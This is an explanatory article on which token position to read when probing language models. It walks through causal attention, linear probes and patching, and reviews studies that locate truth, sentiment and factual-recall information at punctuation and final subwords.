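# Which token position to read when probing language models

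## What a probe reads, and the token positions it can read from

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal vectors hold. A researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records an internal vector for each, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry information about the label. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Yonatan Belinkov writes that the first such experiments were perhaps those of Köhn and of Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 separately trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector.

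Static embeddings gave each word only one vector, so there was no position to choose. A present-day language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so a 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 640 of them. To test whether the model represents a statement as true, a researcher has to decide which of the 640 to give to the probe. According to *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026), the common starting point is the last token of the text. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists one other common choice, an average over the tokens of the response. The advantages and drawbacks of the last token both come from how these models pass information between tokens.

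### Hidden states and causal attention

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and sends the row of vectors through a stack of layers. The hidden state h(l, t) is the vector for token t after layer l, with l = 0 for the embedding. Each layer adds two updates to the vector that reaches it:

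h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention update + MLP update

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as the shared channel between the model's components. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

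An attention head computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query q, a key k and a value v. Its update at token t is, up to a final linear map, a weighted sum of values:

update(t) = Σ a(t, s) v(s), where a(t, s) is proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s) / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the weights a(t, s) sum to 1. In a model that generates text from left to right, s runs only from 1 to t, a restriction called causal attention. In the layer equation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the attention term at position i likewise takes only the states at positions 1 to i.

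In a causal language model, the text after token t cannot change the state at t at any layer. The embedding of token t depends only on that token, and the state at t after the first layer depends only on tokens 1 to t. The second layer combines the first-layer states of tokens 1 to t, none of which depends on later tokens, and the same reasoning applies to every layer above. So if two texts are identical up to and including token t, their states at t are identical, and no probe reading those states can distinguish the texts, however powerful it is.

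A later token can draw on more of the text, but its state contains only what the attention heads moved into it, and the model learned what to move by learning to predict the next token. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that this training does not teach a decoder to summarise a sentence in the hidden state of its last token. In one workaround it describes, PromptEOL, the model is prompted to give the meaning of a sentence in one word, and the state is read at the end of the prompt. At that position, predicting the next token is nearly the same task as summarising the sentence.

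A hidden state, though, encodes more than a prediction of the next token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) collects results in which probes recovered syntactic parse trees, factual associations and truthfulness from the residual stream. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that a state also encodes something about tokens further ahead in the response. A probe at a given position therefore reads a mixture of the token itself, context from earlier tokens, and preparation for later ones, in proportions that can change from token to token.

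### One exchange, position by position

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its experiments with a question about the capital of Connecticut. In a shortened version, which contains all the positions that matter, the user asks "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and the model replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford."

A chat model receives the user's text inside a chat template, which surrounds it with fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. In the template Arditi and colleagues give for Google's Gemma models, five tokens, called the post-instruction tokens, follow the user's text: an end-of-turn marker, a newline, a start-of-turn marker, the role name "model" and another newline. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Connecticut" into "Connect" and "icut" and keeps "Hartford" whole, though real tokenizers differ on such splits.

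| Position | Token in the example | Text its state can draw on | Text still to come | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final subword of the entity | "icut", in the question | "What is the capital of Connecticut" | Question mark, template, reply | "?" |
| Instruction-final token | "?" | The whole question | Template, reply | End-of-turn marker |
| Post-instruction tokens | The five template tokens after "?" | The whole question, and the template so far | Rest of the template, reply | The next template token |
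| Prompt-final token | The second newline, last of the five | The whole question and template | The whole reply | "The" |
| Exact answer token | "Hartford" | The prompt, and the reply up to and including the answer | Full stop, end of turn | "." |
| Closing full stop | "." | The prompt and the whole sentence of the reply | End of turn | End-of-turn marker |
| End-of-turn token of the reply | The marker that closes the model's turn | The whole exchange | Nothing in this exchange | None: generation stops |

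Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification changes whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. It is easy to read the state one token off, because the model generates "Hartford" from the state at the previous token, "is". The state at "Hartford" exists only once the model has processed that token as input. Likewise, to get a state at the closing end-of-turn marker, the researcher has to run the model over the finished text with the marker included.

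Suppose the model answers the question twice by random sampling, and says "Hartford" once and "New Haven" once. Every state from the first token to the last prompt token is the same both times, so a probe at the end of the prompt must give both answers the same score, though one is right and the other wrong. For this reason, Orgad and colleagues call the end of the prompt an inherently inaccurate place to detect errors. A probe there can still estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, rather than whether a particular answer is correct.

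The instruction-final and prompt-final tokens are useful to compare because both can draw on all of the user's text. Zhao and colleagues note that only the template tokens separate them. Those tokens are the same for every prompt, so they add no information about it. If a probe reads one property better at "?" and another better at the last newline, the difference must therefore come from what the model computed at the template tokens.

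One token can also occupy two of these positions. The question mark in the example is both a punctuation mark and the instruction-final token, and without it "icut" would have been both the final subword and the instruction-final token. Template length varies by model family. Llama 2's template puts a single instruction marker after the user's text, while Gemma's puts five tokens there. The end-of-turn marker occurs twice in the example, once after each speaker, and papers may use the term for either. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses "end-of-turn" for the marker that closes the user's turn, "role-marker" for the token that names the assistant, and "final-prompt" for the newline before generation.

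### The linear probe and its score

The usual probe is linear. It takes one hidden state h and returns one number:

s = w·h + b

The vector w has as many entries as h, and w·h is their dot product. The number b shifts all scores by the same amount. For a yes-or-no property, a positive s means yes, and a logistic function can turn s into a probability. More flexible probes with hidden layers usually perform better. But Barez and colleagues warn that such a probe may compute the property itself from other signals in the vector, so its success shows less about what the model represents.

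There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression, which Orgad and colleagues used, adjusts w and b to fit the labels of the training examples. The difference-in-means direction needs no fitting at all:

w = (mean hidden state of the positive class) − (mean hidden state of the negative class)

Such a direction for a concept is always specific to a layer and a token position. Arditi and colleagues computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, separately for each layer and each post-instruction token. The smaller Gemma model in their study has 18 layers and five such tokens, so one set of prompts gives 90 different directions.

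The researcher chooses a token position twice, first when estimating w and again when applying it to a new text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) separates these two steps and uses the last token for both in its main experiments. Other designs average many states into one or score every token, so a direction estimated at one position may be applied to states with a quite different mean and spread.

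Most studies compare probes by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives a probe catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging is lowered. The area equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Suppose three correct replies score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and −1.0. The correct reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

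AUROC depends only on the ranking, so neither b nor the share of positives in the data affects it. It is convenient for comparing positions, but it can overstate how well a detector would work in deployment, because two datasets may each have an AUROC of 0.95 and still need different thresholds. When the target is a quantity rather than a class, such as how strongly a model prefers a task, researchers report the correlation between predicted and actual values.

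### Decodable, concentrated, used

Suppose a probe at "Hartford" separates correct from wrong replies with an AUROC of 0.9. This result supports the claim that information about correctness can be decoded at that token, but not that the information is concentrated there or that the model uses it there.

Even to claim only that information can be decoded, the researcher must rule out that the probe succeeded by using some simpler signal. Control tasks with random labels are one way to check. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent than a high score is that it is present, since the information may be in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The researcher can be sure that information is absent only when it comes from later tokens, because causal attention prevents the model from using them at the current position.

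To find where information is concentrated, a researcher can run a sweep, training a separate probe at each of many positions and comparing the results. Orgad and colleagues did this for every layer and every token from the last one of the question to the last one of the reply, and found that detection was best at the exact answer tokens. The best layer can differ between tokens, so to compare positions fairly when they evaluated detectors, they chose the layer for each token separately, using validation data. If probes work equally well at ten neighbouring tokens, the information is decodable at all of them but not concentrated at any one. A peak shows only where that kind of probe reads the information most easily, and Barez and colleagues caution that transformers often represent the same information redundantly in many places.

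To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to interfere with the computation. In activation patching, the researcher replaces a hidden state in one run with a state from another run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If M is some measure of the output, then

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

In the example, the other run could ask about Vermont, whose capital is Montpelier. At some middle layer, the researcher replaces the state at "icut" with the state from the end of "Vermont". M could be the model's raw score for "Hartford" minus its score for "Montpelier", taken at the token where the answer is due. A large drop in M would mean that the later computation relied on the state at "icut". Here M may well not change, because the reply repeats the word "Connecticut" before the answer and the model can take the name from there. The lack of an effect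 therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the information.

Replacing a whole state also replaces everything else in it. To test the probe's own direction, Barez and colleagues describe a narrower patch that swaps only the part of the state the probe reads. For a single direction w it amounts to

h′ = h + ((w·h_source − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

This change alters only the component along w, giving h′ the same probe score as the source state. If the output shifts, the model uses the information the probe detects.

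Steering needs no second run. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction v, often a difference in means, to the hidden states, h′ = h + αv, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Arditi and colleagues read each direction at a single post-instruction token, but when they steered with one, they added it at every token of the text. Success in such an experiment is evidence that the direction matters, but it is little evidence about the token the direction came from. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use, so the result shows causal influence without explaining the mechanism.

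How well a probe can decode information from a token does not always match how much the model uses that token. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the objects' tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little from the same tokens, but patching them flipped the answer. These were vision models, so the result does not show how often the same happens in language models.

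A language model has no more attention after its last layer, so the final hidden state at "icut" is used only to predict the question mark. A probe may still read "Connecticut" from it, but patching it would not change the probability of "Hartford".

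## Truth and sentiment at the punctuation that ends a statement

A full stop has the same embedding whatever sentence it ends. If a probe at the full stop can distinguish true statements from false ones, attention must have carried that information there from earlier tokens. Closing punctuation is therefore the simplest example of a summary position, a token whose hidden state carries information about the preceding text beyond the token's own meaning. Two papers from 2023, one on sentiment and one on truth, did much to establish closing punctuation as a position to probe. Both studied models that are now several generations old, and later work has confirmed only some of their findings.

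### Sentiment at commas and full stops

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-2 small short film reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", which it had to continue with a positive or a negative word. Some attention heads at the last token took the sentiment directly from "horrible" and "hated". Other heads wrote the sentiment to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and heads at the last token also read it from there.

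The evidence about punctuation comes from a harder task, which needed a larger model, Pythia-2.8b. In each story, one person loves parties and another hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". The researchers measured the model's raw score for "excited" minus its score for "nervous". The attention heads that mattered most for the answer attended mainly to the comma that ends "John hates parties," and less to the words before it.

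A head can attend to a token without taking anything from it that affects the answer, so Tigges and colleagues patched the commas. They froze the attention weights and replaced only the value vectors, using values from a version of the story with the preferences reversed. Without the freeze, the model could simply have stopped attending to the commas. They compared three patches:

- Replacing the values of the whole preference phrases, commas included, reduced the score difference by 75%.
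- Replacing the values of the words but not the commas reduced it by 38%.
- Replacing the values of the two commas alone reduced it by 37%.

The two commas thus mattered about as much as all the words they followed. They were only a partial bottleneck, since half of the effect still came directly from the words. Because attention was frozen, the figures measure only how much passed through the commas under one fixed attention pattern. A model free to change its attention might have compensated.

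In another variant, the researchers ended the preferences with full stops and inserted irrelevant sentences about each person's hat after the preferences. They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

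With nothing inserted, the full stops had less than a third of the phrases' effect. With 22 tokens inserted, they had 15% more effect than the phrases. Tigges and colleagues suggested that summaries may matter more as models handle longer texts, but called the result a first step. The ratio would rise if the full stops gained influence or if the phrases lost it, and the four figures don't show which happened. Twenty-two tokens is also at most a sentence or two.

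"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" tested the effect on natural text with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. The test used only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the component of the hidden states along a sentiment direction at every token and every layer cut accuracy to 62% and the score difference by 71%. Removing it only at commas cut accuracy by 18 points and the score difference by 18%. The commas therefore account for nearly half of the total effect on accuracy, which is the figure the paper stresses, and about a quarter of the effect on the score difference.

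The researchers also replaced the entire state at each comma with the average comma state, which removes everything specific to the review. This had about the same effect, lowering accuracy by 19 points and the score difference by 17%. Nearly all the information the model used from the commas for this task therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

### The Chicago and Toronto prompts

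Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to decide where to look for a representation of truth. They gave Llama 2 models one example labelled TRUE, one labelled FALSE, and then an unlabelled case: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". In a second prompt, they replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true. They patched hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) after each patch.

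This gives a grid with one number per hidden state. A high number means that replacing that state alone pushed the model towards calling the Chicago statement true. Replacing states before the city name has no effect, because the prompts are identical up to that point.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of states stood out. The first was at the city name and probably encodes which city it is. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. When the researchers applied the model's output layer directly to these states, the top-scoring tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE". The third was at the last word of the statement, "Canada", and the full stop after it.

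Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that this middle group of states stores the truth of the statement, because the states come at the end of the statement, where both the city and the country are available, and changing them changes the verdict. But the patching result alone also fits other explanations. Swapping Chicago for Toronto changes the city and its country as well as the truth of the statement, and the transplanted state may have carried any of these. If it carried only "this city is in Canada", later layers could still have compared that with the country named in the statement.

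The hypothesis therefore needed other evidence, so the researchers read the model's state at the full stop. In the 13B model, they used layer 15, the last layer at which the middle group had an effect. They dropped the labelled examples so that the model was not prompted to judge truth. They then plotted the states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. True and false statements separated clearly in the top two components. Probes also transferred across topics. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

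When Marks and Tegmark read the last word instead of the full stop, the top principal components sometimes reflected the word itself. Statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. Truth may still have been represented at the last word, since these components show only the largest differences and a trained probe might have found a smaller one. But a probe there can also succeed by learning which words tend to end true statements. A probe on layer 0 can expose this shortcut. Marks and Tegmark had guarded against it by sampling countries for false statements with the same frequencies as for true ones. The full stop is the same token in every example, although the model's state there may still contain information about the word before it.

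### Steering the end of the statement

To test whether the model used what the probes found, Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the middle group of states. They took the directions from one set of statements and applied them to statements about Spanish words. If PD is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect of making false statements look true is

effect = (PD for steered false statements − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

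An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements.

In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when used to make false statements look true, and 0.97 when used to make true statements look false. A logistic regression direction from the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Two directions from the same token can therefore be similarly accurate as probes but differ greatly in how much they influence the output.

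These results go further than the Chicago patch, because a direction learned from cities cannot insert the fact that Toronto is in Canada into a sentence about the Spanish word for meat. However, one of the control directions also worked. It was the difference-in-means direction from a dataset of non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, and it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Yet probes trained on this dataset did worse than chance on some sets where true statements tend to be improbable text. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this direction steered well because truth and probability are strongly correlated (r = 0.95) in the Spanish statements. The steering experiment therefore shows that the model is sensitive to something related to truth at the end of the statement, but it does not cleanly separate truth from plausibility. The experiment also changed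 the last word and the full stop together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

The importance of this position varied by model. The 7B and 13B models gathered information about the whole statement at the full stop. The 70B model did so for the city statements but not for the Spanish ones.

### Zeroing and swapping punctuation in three models

If models generally relied on information stored at punctuation, removing the punctuation should hurt their performance, and keeping little else should be enough to preserve it. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, using GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They first fine-tuned each model on RuleTaker, a set of small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with the answers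 True, False and Unknown. After fine-tuning, the models answered 93% to 96% of held-out puzzles correctly.

The researchers set hidden states to zero at one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the full stops and the question mark, and as sufficient if accuracy did not collapse when they zeroed everything else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

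The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for summaries at punctuation than it first appears, because Chauhan and colleagues found different results for the question mark and the full stops. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. In the example puzzle, it is also the final token, from which a causal model gives its answer. If the test prompts all end this way, any token in that position, punctuation or not, would probably have passed the test in the late layers. The full stops, which end the facts and rules, were necessary only in layers 0 to 4 and were not sufficient there.

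Zeroing is also a crude method, as a result at layer 4 shows. GPT-2 did well when every token except the question mark was zeroed, but badly when only the full stops were zeroed. The researchers then kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops, and restored from one in 15 to four in five of the other tokens. Accuracy fell as they restored more. They suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. Whatever the reason, a model that does worse with more of its input intact is working under conditions absent from its training, so findings about which tokens are "necessary" or "sufficient" here apply to a damaged model.

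Their second method avoids this problem because it replaces the model's states with real ones from another prompt, as the Chicago patch did. Suppose one prompt opens with "Dave is nice." and another with "Ben is purple." The researchers moved the state at the first full stop from the second prompt into the first, and asked the model whether Ben is purple. If it answered as though it had read the second prompt, the moved state contained that fact.

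Swapping the first sentence's full stop worked in just over 20% of cases at most layers in DeepSeek, but in about 60% at layer 4. In GPT-2 the success rate also peaked at layer 4. When the researchers swapped the sentence's words and left its full stop alone, the success rate started high and then dropped sharply. In both models, this drop coincided with the peak for swapping the full stop. Chauhan and colleagues infer that the sentence's content moves to its full stop over the first four layers. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect at any layer.

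It is unclear why Gemma differs. The researchers suggest that models may rely less on punctuation as their context windows grow, but the windows they list do not fit that order: about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. They also suggest that the cause may be distillation, since Gemma learned by imitating a larger model. Fine-tuning differed too, as the researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights but only a small added set in the other two models. Because the three models differ in so many ways, the experiment shows that their use of punctuation varies, but not what it depends on.

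### A full stop in two different places

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, returned to the city statements with Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes at every layer and found that the choice of layer matters even with the reading position fixed at the full stop. In a 32-layer Llama model, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The early probes had apparently learned something like whether the city and the country belong together. Probes trained on plain statements worked on negated ones only in the middle layers.

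The full stop is also less informative when the model has to compute the answer. For statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, the best probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.8. Performance had already dropped with lists of three cities.

In their main comparison, Poulis and colleagues used two versions of the prompt. One contained only the statement, and the probe read its full stop. The other put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and the probe read the colon. For simple facts, the truth directions from the two versions were almost orthogonal. Because the versions differed in both wording and the token read, the researchers ran controls that changed one element at a time.

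| Text around the statement | Token read | Direction compared with that of the statement alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" before, "Answer:" after | Colon | Very different |
| The same, with "Answer." after | Full stop after "Answer" | Very different, and close to the direction at the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" before, nothing after | The statement's own full stop | Very similar |
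| An unrelated instruction or random words before, "Answer:" after | Colon | Different at most layers, but less so than with the question about correctness |

Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Adding the question about correctness also made little difference, as long as the probe still read the statement's own full stop. The direction changed when the probe read a position after the word "Answer". The full stops after "France" and "Answer" are the same token, but at the second one the model is about to output its verdict.

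The question still affected how well the probes transferred. At layer 25, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts when the prompt contained only the statements, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked about correctness and ended with "Answer:". With unrelated text in place of the question, transfer was about as weak as with the bare statements. The cue to answer therefore changed the probe direction even without a relevant question, but transfer improved only when the question was also present. A probe trained on bare statements will probably need retraining before it is used on a chat prompt that ends in a request for an answer, even if both texts end in the same character.

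### Training on every token of a statement

All the truth probes so far read one fixed token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) call this a flawed assumption in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They argue that the truth of "Boston is in the US." is settled at the words that complete the statement, and that the model is not guaranteed to carry the signal intact to the full stop. They also note that a probe trained on last tokens makes confident predictions at words like "the" and "city", before the text contains a claim.

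Their alternative, called sAwMIL, uses multiple-instance learning, a method for data in which only groups of items have labels. Such a group is called a bag. Here the bag is a statement and the items are the hidden states of its tokens. A positive label means that at least one token in the bag carries the signal, without specifying which. A negative label means that none does. Training has three stages:

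1. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks the widest possible margin between two classes, learns from whole bags. It tries to find the few tokens in each positive bag that set it apart from the negative ones.
2. The method scores every token in the positive bags and marks the highest-scoring ones as positive. A setting fixes what share of tokens may qualify. The token must also belong to the part that completes the statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
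3. An ordinary support vector machine learns from these individual token labels.

The second stage is restricted because attention is causal, so the states over "The city of Riga is in" cannot depend on which country comes next. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three such probes, for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, and combined their scores into probabilities. For the "neither" class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

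The sAwMIL probe was compared with probes trained only on last tokens, using 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters and about 22,700 statements from three datasets, which covered cities, medicines and word meanings. Each probe classified statements from the last token alone and then from all tokens. When given all tokens, probes trained on single tokens labelled each statement by its highest-scoring token. The probes trained only on last tokens did much worse with all tokens than with the last token alone. The sAwMIL probe did about equally well in both settings and transferred better to datasets it had not seen.

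This is evidence that a probe can find a truth signal without being restricted to the full stop in advance. It is weaker evidence that the full stop is a bad position to probe. A three-way support vector machine trained on last tokens performed about as well as sAwMIL when tested on last tokens. It failed when it also had to score words like "the", but its training had included no states from such tokens, so the failure shows that a direction learned at one position may not work at others. The binary probes had a further disadvantage because they were trained only on true and false statements, so they could assign "neither" only when a separate uncertainty rule did not yield either label. Because sAwMIL's second stage accepts only tokens that complete the statement, it can locate the signal only in the last words or the punctuation attached to them.

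The researchers then steered the models with the directions they had found. They intervened at the last token before the completing word, for instance "in", where the model is choosing the country. For each direction they measured how the log-probability of the correct word changed when they pushed forwards and backwards, and did the same for a random control sequence of equal length:

interaction = (change for correct word, forwards − backwards) − (change for control, forwards − backwards)

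They divided its absolute value by the residual standard deviation so that models and datasets could be compared. At the strongest setting, averaged over 48 combinations of model and dataset, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's direction for true statements and 0.155 for difference-in-means. These figures are on a different scale from those of Marks and Tegmark, where 1 meant a complete reversal. TTPD, a method that separates truth from whether a sentence contains a negation, reached 0.411 despite training only on last tokens. Finding a direction with a large effect therefore doesn't require training on every token, and the smaller effect of difference-in-means may be due as much to the method as to the token position.

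### What patching adds to a probe

In the party stories, a probe could probably have read John's preference from either "hates" or the comma, but only patching could show how much the model's answer depended on each.

Patching can also show when a token stops mattering. After the first few layers of GPT-2, replacing the states over the first sentence's words with those from a new sentence no longer made the model answer from the new sentence, because the relevant information had already been copied to other tokens. The original states may well still contain the old sentence, in which case a probe would keep finding it at layers where the model no longer uses it from those positions.

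Results from Gemma models suggest that probing the full stop and replacing its state can give very different evidence. Poulis and colleagues found that probes at the full stop transferred well among simple factual tasks in Gemma 2 models, including one with 2 billion parameters. In a Gemma model of similar size, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at a sentence's full stop, and the answers barely changed. The tasks and the fine-tuning differ, so the findings don't contradict each other. But they fit a model that has the information at the full stop and gets it from other tokens when answering, since the words of the original sentence were still available when only the full stop was replaced.

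For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues removed a single direction at the commas alone and measured the resulting loss. The truth experiments were similar but less targeted. The Chicago patch replaced the full stop's entire state, and the later steering shifted the state along a truth direction at both the last word and the full stop. An experiment that changed only the truth component, and only at the full stop, would directly test whether the model uses the state that many truth probes read.

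## Names and multi-token words at their final subword

Tokenizers often split names and rare words into several subwords, so a researcher who wants the model's representation of an entity has several hidden states to choose from. The usual choice is the state at the final subword, which can represent the whole name much as the state at a closing full stop can represent a whole statement. In a left-to-right model, this is the first state that can depend on the full name. For example, at "Space" in "The Space Needle", the tower in Seattle, the model has processed only "The Space", which could continue as "Space Station" or "Space Jam". It has processed the full name only at the last subword, "le".

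A model can sometimes identify a name before reading all of it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower. Access to the full name also doesn't guarantee that the state at the final subword contains much information about it. The best-known evidence that the state does contain this information comes from patching.

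### Tracing a fact to its subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that locates the hidden states a model relies on when it recalls a fact. It compares three runs of one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
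2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of the embeddings, so the model loses track of what the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

If P is the probability of "Seattle", then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

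indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Resetting only the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Resetting late-layer states at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

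Resetting only the MLP updates at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention updates. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the complete subject and add stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

Causal tracing favours the last subword to some extent, because restoring an early-layer state at "Space" leaves the noise on the later subwords. The result also depends on where the researcher puts the noise. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) applied the method to GPT-2 XL with noise on the relation ("is in downtown") instead of the subject, and the strongest effect moved to the last relation token. That was also the last token of the prompt, so the shift may be partly because the model answers from there. Still, a strong effect at "le" is evidence of where the model uses information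 about the subject, but weak evidence of where it represents the whole question.

In newer models, the last subject token still appears to matter, but the earlier account of which component matters there has held up less well. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the Qwen-based models, early attention layers had a large effect at the last subject token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had found something similar in GPT-J, and suggested that attention there was grouping several tokens into one name. But when Choe and colleagues cut out the most important attention layer in a small Qwen model, the effect fell by only 8%, while cutting out the most important MLP layer reduced it by 84%. A later experiment, which blocked attention outputs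 entirely, again suggested that attention was important. This dispute matters little for a probe on the residual stream, which contains both attention and MLP updates.

The effect also appears at names the model has generated. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama 3 and Mistral models for lists, such as three cities in a country. Early MLPs mattered both at the subject and at the answers the model had already given.

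### What the model adds at the last subject token

Causal tracing shows that a state matters, but not what it contains. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the contents by applying the model's output layer to intermediate states, which turns each state into a ranking of the vocabulary. For the state at the last subject token of "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark" ranked near the top, although none of these words is in the name.

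To measure this, the researchers collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, split them into tokens, and removed common words and word fragments. The tokens that remained formed a set A of likely attributes. The attributes rate of a hidden state is then

attributes rate = (number of its 50 top-ranked tokens that are in A) / 50

They compared four positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J: the first subject token, the last subject token, the token after the subject, and the end of the prompt. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rate at the other three positions. Static embeddings had much lower rates. Even the best embedding among a subject's tokens averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

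Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment. When they zeroed the MLP updates at the last subject token in ten consecutive early layers, the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Most of the added attributes therefore seem to come from the MLPs' weights rather than from other words in the prompt.

The model also uses this state when it answers. In 68.2% of queries, at least one attention layer's update to the end of the prompt had the model's eventual answer as its top token. Blocking attention to the last subject token alone reduced that share to 37.7%, and blocking attention to the whole subject reduced it to 30.2%. The last token therefore accounted for about four fifths of the drop.

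However, the enriched state holds many facts about the subject, and the answer, which depends on the rest of the prompt, does not stand out among them. When attention extracted the answer, that answer's average rank at the subject token was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. A probe for one attribute, such as a person's profession, has to learn which part of the state contains it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is approximate, because the output layer fits early states poorly. Some of the rise across layers could reflect a better fit, although the rate kept rising in the last few layers, where the fit is good.

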